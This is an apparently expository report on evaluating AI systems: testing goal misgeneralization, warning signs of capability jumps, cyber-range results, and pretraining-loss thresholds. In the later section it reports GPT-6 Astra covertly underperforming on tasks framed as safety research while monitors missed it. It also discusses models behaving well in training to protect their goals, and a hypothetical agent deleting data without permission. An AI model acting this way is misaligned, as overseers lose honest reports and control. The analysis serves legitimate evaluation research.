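Models can draw such conclusions about themselves. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model fine-tuned on insecure code could report that its code was insecure, and that training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it act in other ways as if it were from that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) calls this kind of inference inductive, because the model finds a pattern in many examples. In abductive inference, a model uses facts it learned earlier to explain new observations. For instance, a model that had read that Pangolin replies in German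 might infer that Pangolin wrote a set of unsigned German replies.

Emergent misalignment could have a similar cause, if a model infers from its own insecure code that it is a malicious assistant. Li, Dai and colleagues doubt this. In their experiments, harmful answers depended on distance from the training data after harmful fine-tuning, but not when prompts gave the models an evil persona.

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that out-of-context reasoning led five language models to false conclusions as well as true ones. Suppose the training data describe several people who live in Lyon, speak French and happen to play chess. A model that learns of another Lyon resident may reasonably infer that this person speaks French, but it may also infer, without good reason, that they play chess. A model could make the same mistake about its developers' wishes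 if it learned them from a few examples that also shared an irrelevant feature.

A model's knowledge of AI training could also affect how it behaves during training. According to *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, there is evidence that models sometimes adjust their actions because of how those actions will affect future checkpoints, the versions of the model saved later in training. In some cases, they describe these checkpoints as future versions of themselves.

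If a model behaves well in training to keep its current goals, it will earn high rewards whether or not those goals are good. A model that takes its successors into account may have no bad goals to protect, but evaluators can't assume its behavior in training was simply a response to the rewards.

### Scoring competence and conduct separately

An evaluator can test for goal misgeneralization by changing the setting and scoring the system's competence separately from whether it behaves as intended. Suppose a developer has trained a coding agent to ask permission before deleting anything. The evaluator gives the agent 200 tasks in code projects like those in its training and 200 in an unfamiliar hospital database. Each task involves a deletion that requires permission.

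| | Code projects | Hospital database |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 | 200 |
| Agent got as far as the deletion | 180 | 120 |
| Asked first | 171 | 78 |
| Deleted without asking | 9 | 42 |

The agent scores 95.5% in the code projects and 79% in the database if the evaluator counts every task that ended without an unauthorized deletion. But in 80 of the database tasks it never got far enough to delete anything, so those tasks don't measure its restraint. In the tasks where it did get that far, it asked first 95% of the time in the code projects and 65% in the database. If a more capable successor reached the deletion in 180 database tasks and still asked first 65% of the time, unauthorized deletions would rise from 42 to 63, even though its restraint was the same.

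Langosco and colleagues scored skill and conduct separately, but on different levels. They counted deaths and other failures of skill on levels like those in training, and missed coins on levels with a moved coin. Measuring both in the new setting is better, because a change that affects conduct may also affect competence.

The evaluator also has to choose settings where the intended rule and its likely substitutes would lead to different behavior. If every deletion in training came with a warning message, the agent may have learned to ask permission whenever it sees a warning. The evaluator could detect this by testing the agent on a familiar code project without the warnings, but not by moving it to a hospital database that still has them. The test should also include harmless tasks that need no permission, because an agent that asks about everything would get a perfect score on the deletions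 while repeating Gopher's mistake.

When the agent deletes something without asking, the evaluator can repeat the task with an explicit instruction to get permission first. If the agent then complies, it was able to recognize the deletion and ask about it, so the original problem was its behavior rather than its ability. If it still fails, it may not have understood what the command would do.

An evaluator can repeat the test in settings increasingly far from the training data and see whether behavior gets worse before competence does. If it does, and the gap is larger in more capable models, that would support Soares. If behavior holds up wherever competence does, that would support Pope and Millidge, at least for the settings tested and as long as the models did not behave better because they recognized the test.

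## Which signs can serve as warnings of a capability jump

A capability jump is a rise in ability from one model to the next that is much larger than expected from the earlier trend. Developers can test how a model behaves in unfamiliar settings only once they have the model, but they would like to know about a possible jump earlier, so that they can delay the release, restrict access or extend the safety tests. A warning sign is evidence that a dangerous jump is more likely, found early enough to act on.

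Four abilities matter most. A system that can do AI research may speed up the development of its successors. One that can carry out cyberattacks can cause harm directly and might also break out of its containment. One that can work for days without supervision makes many decisions that nobody checks. A system that recognizes tests, or reasons about how training will change it, can make every other measurement misleading.

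A good warning sign for these abilities would meet five criteria.

| Criterion | How a sign can fail it |
|---|---|
| It tracks real generalization | The score rises because the training data contain semantic duplicates of the test |
| It comes early | The score rises only in the model that already has the dangerous ability |
| It raises few false alarms | The score also leaps when an evaluator changes the harness |
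| Targeted training cannot easily produce it | A few thousand lookalike puzzles are enough for a high score |
| It survives poor elicitation or a model that holds back | A capable model gets a low score |

Elicitation means trying to get a model to show its full ability on a test, for instance by giving it better prompts, more tools or more time to reason. Some of the criteria conflict. For example, an evaluator who lowers the score that triggers an alarm gets earlier warnings but more false ones.

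### Whether abilities really appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as adding three-digit numbers, accuracy stayed low across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted the rise.

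Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method produced many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has five digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the expected score is p⁵. As p rises in equal steps from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the curves became smooth.

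Today's measures have a similar problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long people take on the software tasks that the model solves half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

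Giving partial credit on a task can reveal progress before the first complete success. Even if these partial scores rise smoothly, the danger can still appear suddenly. For example, a network intrusion may need every step to work, in which case an attacker who completes 90% of them gains nothing.

Researchers have tried to predict when abilities will appear. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that scores on some tests stayed near chance until a model's error in predicting text fell below a threshold, regardless of the model's size. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on a task made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They could sometimes use this to predict whether the ability would appear in models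 trained with up to four times as much computation.

Both methods need someone to choose the task in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of prediction error. That fairly describes the last few years, so we can't yet forecast any particular danger from a forecast of better text prediction.

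### From no successes to every run

Cyberattack tests provide the best-documented jump of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small, weakly defended company network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the first version of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10. The later version also solved an industrial control range in 3 of 10 attempts.

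AISI then spent five months working with a security company to build a much harder range, Zero Energy. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path built in for models to find. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
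| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The perfect scores may therefore overstate how well the models would do on the network as AISI designed it. AISI's chief executive nevertheless said the institute had expected the network to remain unbeaten for much longer.

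The change hardly showed in shorter tests. The security company Irregular also compared Astra with Sol, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes these averages for short, separate challenges.

| Challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Small gains on short tasks can become large ones on long tasks, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. If an attack had 32 steps, a model with a 94% chance of completing each step would finish the attack 14% of the time, and one with a 99% chance would finish it 72% of the time. Sol's high scores were a sign that many of the necessary skills were in place, but no one could tell from them how soon a model would combine those skills. Greater reliability may not fully explain the jump, because AISI also saw the Astra models form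 hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

Irregular also reported that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, while AISI found that it broke into a hardened network in every completed run. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the targets, the time allowed and the starting access may all have differed. But AISI's finding would have surprised anyone who had read only Irregular's report.

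According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Astra may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the original test can no longer serve as a warning of a capability jump, because no later model can score above 100%.

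### Judgment about research

For AI research, the most relevant test is *TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026). To separate judgment from coding skill, a model designs experiments and draws conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while a fixed coding agent runs them. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power.

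That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it takes about three and a half months to go from matching the best attempt to being 2.3 times as efficient. Someone following the trend could have foreseen that it would pass the best attempt, though there were only eight tasks, all of which can be run and scored within a test. A steady trend like this is useful for planning even without a jump.

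Anthropic has a similarly named benchmark, TASTE, which uses 92 pairs of research proposals to measure whether a model prefers the same ones as experienced AI safety researchers. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 48% of the labels at low reasoning effort and 60% at maximum effort, compared with 50% for random guessing. With only 92 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a modest improvement in judgment would be hard to detect.

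Evidence from inside a company could be better. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index of checkable tasks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated that AI might account for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said it had no decisive evidence. It also warned that overfitting to benchmarks could have inflated the 1.9 figure.

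nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers another explanation. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may only have gained later from the same large-scale reinforcement learning. In that case the acceleration would be a poor sign that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

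A test that developers had not trained for would help decide between these explanations. When Epoch AI looked for the earlier acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, it found none. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on such conditions. A speed-up only on the kinds of task that developers train for is weaker evidence of general progress than one that also appears on other tasks.

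### How well a model predicts text

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before reinforcement learning. It is the same idea as the "surprise" that researchers use to look for leaks in models trained on old text, but averaged over tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives the last three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 as it reaches them. Its loss on those words is

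−(ln 0.5 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.1)/3 ≈ 1.54.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is also called log-perplexity. Here perplexity is about 4.6, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely words. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the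 speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

The size of the break is uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer makes longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, which would hide some of the early progress and exaggerate the later speed-up.

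The break may also have an ordinary explanation. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If gw is right, we should not expect the steep decline to continue for long. But the break would still have been a valid warning about the next few releases, because two years of progress arriving at once can produce a jump just as a new discovery can.

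Pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, so it misses a different kind of jump. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

In 2026, OpenAI's loss showed a break, but Techkoll reports no matching break in either the ECI or METR's own index. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores without much change in loss. GPT-6 Astra jumped on Zero Energy and ARC-AGI-3, but the missing break means it did not clearly jump on an average of many benchmarks, so an evaluator has to say in advance which measure will count.

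### Which sign moved first in 2026

The main results can be placed on one timeline. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are those told earlier, on the semi-private games.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI's pretraining loss begins to fall faster, according to METR's later fit |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones; the best listed ARC-AGI-3 score is 0.50% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3; AISI later finds that it cannot solve Zero Energy |
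| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 scores 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra scores up to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3; AISI later finds that it can solve Zero Energy |
| October | *TasteVal* puts Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of the best expert attempts |
| November 22 | OpenAI publishes its loss data |
| December 1 | AISI publishes the Zero Energy results |

ARC-AGI-3 gave no warning of the first cyber success, since the leading scores were still below 1% when Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. The model that solved ARC-AGI-3 also solved Zero Energy, the harder cyber range. Opus 5's 30% score on ARC-AGI-3 came six weeks before GPT-6 Astra, but Opus 5 was from another company, and there is evidence that it had practiced on similar games.

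Loss changed first on this timeline because pretraining comes before reinforcement learning. The public learned of the change nine months later, after GPT-6 Astra was already in use, so it could have served as a warning only to people inside OpenAI.

Release dates are a poor way to tell whether one ability appears before another. A company tests one finished model on everything and publishes the scores together. OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score alongside 100% on ExploitBench and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. If one of those abilities had appeared a month before the others during training, the announcement would look the same. OpenAI's previous major release had come 55 days earlier, so release dates would not show any shorter gap between abilities. Nearly all scores also rise over time, so almost any one of them will seem to come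 before some later ability.

Developers could find out whether ARC-AGI-3 scores give early warning of a jump in cyber capability by running both ARC-AGI-3 and a cyber range on checkpoints saved during training. ARC-AGI-3 scores would be an early sign if they rose several checkpoints before cyber range scores in more than one model.

Outsiders can try a weaker version of this with existing models. AISI says it expects to test other companies' models on its ranges. ARC Prize lists several models with high ARC-AGI-3 scores, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (97.5%), and some with intermediate scores, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 (72.4%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (35.0%). If success on Zero Energy rises with those scores, the games measure something relevant to cyberattacks. If Gemini 4 Argon fails as completely as GPT-5.6 Sol did, the coincidence in GPT-6 Astra probably reflects what OpenAI chose to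 train.

### How often an alarm would be right

Even a fairly accurate sign is wrong most of the time if jumps are rare. Suppose that 1 release in 10 is a jump, and that a sign appears in 80% of jumps and 20% of other releases. Out of 1,000 releases, 100 are jumps and 900 are not. The sign appears in 80 of the jumps and 180 of the others, so the chance that an alarm is right is

80/(80 + 180) ≈ 31%.

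A second sign with the same accuracy helps a good deal if the two are independent. Both appear in 64 of the 100 jumps and 36 of the other 900 releases, so when both appear, a jump occurs 64% of the time.

Warning signs in AI models are seldom independent, because the same training can affect more than one of them. A developer who adds a million generated puzzles to the training data may raise scores on both altered problems and unfamiliar games without improving the abilities that matter. If a second sign follows 60% of false alarms and 90% of true ones, seeing it multiplies the odds that the alarm is true by only 1.5.

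| Alarm | Jumps flagged, of 100 | Others flagged, of 900 | Chance the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Two independent signs | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Two signs that share a cause | 72 | 108 | 40% |

The second sign then adds only 9 percentage points. An evaluator should therefore combine signs that developers are unlikely to influence in the same way, such as pretraining loss and success on a new private cyber range, instead of two puzzle benchmarks.

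ARC Prize lists 38 models or model families between June 9 and November 20, 2026. At the invented rates, a single sign would have produced about ten alarms for these releases, of which about three would have been correct. That would be manageable if each alarm led to a week of extra testing, but very disruptive if each one stopped a release for months.

Nobody knows how reliably these signs predict a capability jump. To estimate this, someone would have to define a jump, list the signs in advance, and then record every release, including those without a jump. People usually choose signs after a jump because they appeared before it, so the signs are guaranteed to fit past cases.

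### Why a low score reassures little

The absence of a warning sign is less reassuring if the test can miss what the model is able to do. In the example with one sign, the sign is absent in 20 of the jumps and 720 of the other releases, so a release without it has a 2.7% chance of being a jump. If poor elicitation or a model that holds back hides the sign in half of the jumps where it would otherwise have appeared, the sign is absent in 60 jumps, and the chance rises to 7.7%.

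Elicitation can fail for mundane reasons. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, and a model can also look incapable because it ran out of tokens or refused the task. Evaluators can reduce these errors with more effort, but they can never be sure they have done enough.

A model that recognizes a test may perform differently depending on what it thinks the test is for. It might behave more carefully than in ordinary use, or do less than it could. METR looked for this before the release of GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and helped establish that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. Such a review depends on the model's written reasoning accurately reflecting what it does. OpenAI also filled in a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model, which gave METR more confidence in the scores.

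In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported a case of a model holding back. OpenAI framed matched coding tasks either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capability framing, and it didn't tell users that it was doing less. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

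The lower performance was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. So this isn't evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities to seem weak, but it does show that a model's score can depend on what the work seems to be for. A test for dangerous abilities may look a lot like safety research, and the same model would have triggered an alarm set at 13% under one description of the work but not under the other.

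OpenAI's safety overview for Astra lists monitoring of the model's full runs, including its written reasoning, among the safeguards, but the monitors mostly missed the behavior. Comparing matched tasks worked better, for the same reason that comparing rot-12 with rot-13 works. If only the framing changes and the average scores differ, nobody has to judge whether any single answer is suspicious. Evaluators could present the tasks in any capability test under several descriptions and treat the highest score as the best estimate. This method would still miss a model that holds back under every description.

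A low score may not show that a model lacks a capability, because the model can fail on purpose. But a model can't break into a network unless it is able to, so evaluators should give successes more weight than failures once they have ruled out contamination and cheating.

### Rating the tests

The table rates how well each kind of test described so far works as a warning sign. A test can get a low rating here and still be excellent for another purpose.

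| Kind of test | Tracks generalization | Comes early | Few false alarms | Hard to train for | Survives low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered familiar problems | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Generated problems | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Private games without instructions | Good | Fair | Unclear | Fair | Poor |
| Models trained on old text | Good | Poor | Unclear | Good | Fair |
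| New discoveries | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Fair |
| Realistic cyber ranges | Good | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Research judgment | Fair | Good | Unclear | Fair | Poor |
| Pretraining loss | Fair | Good | Unclear | Fair | Good |

Contamination checks aren't in the table because they don't measure ability. They help an evaluator decide how far to believe the other results.

Altered versions of known problems come too late to give much warning about the leading models, which have already closed most of the gap between their scores on the original and altered versions. Developers can also train models on any type of alteration that has become known. Problem generators share that weakness, but an evaluator can use them to raise the difficulty gradually and score the model at each level, which may reveal progress before the model can solve long problems.

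ARC-AGI-3 rates well on generalization because its private games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones. It rates only "fair" on resistance to training because practice on similar games probably explains part of the rise in scores. Its false alarm rate will remain unclear until evaluators test more high-scoring models on dangerous abilities.

Discoveries and cyber ranges give the fewest false alarms because they come late. A proof of a famous conjecture or a successful intrusion is already the ability in question, or close to it. Low effort affects discoveries somewhat less, because one success in many attempts is enough. Models trained on old text offer the cleanest control of the training data, but existing ones are too weak to serve as warnings about a leading lab's next release. They are more useful for finding out how far models in general can go beyond their data.

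*TasteVal*'s steady trend has so far given months of notice of gains in research judgment. It is less certain whether the benchmark tracks the ability to do research outside the test. As of October 2026, METR said that AI systems had yet to carry out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own, although Opus 5.5 was already ahead of the best expert attempts on the benchmark. Abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure as they grow, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

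Pretraining loss is the only sign that rates well on the last criterion. During pretraining, a model has not been through reinforcement learning and is only predicting text, so there is little reason to expect it to deliberately underperform. Measuring the loss also requires no prompts or tools. But the only evidence for it as a warning sign is one clear break at one company, which is far too little to estimate how often it would be wrong.

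### What the companies use as triggers

Developers' safety frameworks require stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain capability thresholds. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Both criteria describe the dangerous ability itself, so the threshold measures the right thing but triggers safeguards only after the model has that ability.

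OpenAI partly made up for this by acting while still uncertain. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. AISI's results, which support the Critical rating, appeared about three months after the release, so the public's first warning came from OpenAI's own early tests. A "cannot rule out" rule gives earlier warnings but more false alarms, which is reasonable for an ability this dangerous.

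The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It also called for a new assessment after six months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework instead used "early warning evaluations", with an alert threshold meant to flag that a model might reach a critical level of ability before the next round of tests.

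Google DeepMind's version, an alert set below the dangerous level, is closest to a true warning sign. The alert level is easy to calculate when an ability grows steadily. If the ability doubles every three months and is tested every three months, the alert has to go off at half the dangerous level. This method doesn't work when one release fails every attempt and the next succeeds in every run, as happened on Zero Energy. No threshold for completed intrusions would have given a warning there, though a threshold for the share of steps completed might have.

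In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how, under the proposal, each lab could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, then commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for such limits. Perplexity limits also have an advantage over limits on computing power because they account for better training methods.

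Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but raised three objections to basing a limit on it. First, loss misses much of what makes models capable, since large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains with almost no change in loss. Second, loss is easy to game. Third, a limit would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica adds, citing Anthropic's reply, that labs waiting at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

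GPT-4o and o3 are good evidence for the first objection, because a limit on loss alone would have treated them as nearly the same model. The second is harder to judge from outside, but a lab could plausibly lower its loss on the test set by training on similar text, and different tokenizers already make companies' figures hard to compare. An outside evaluator could solve part of this by keeping the test text private and measuring loss per character. No data yet supports the third objection, which is about what labs would do under a limit.

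Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements alongside loss. An alarm that goes off when either loss or a capability index leaps would have caught o3, but it would also go off more often. If the two signs were independent and each had the accuracy assumed earlier, the alarm would catch 96 of 100 jumps but also flag 324 of the 900 other releases, so it would be right only 23% of the time. Labs could accept that if an alarm first led to closer testing, with a halt only after the tests confirmed a jump.
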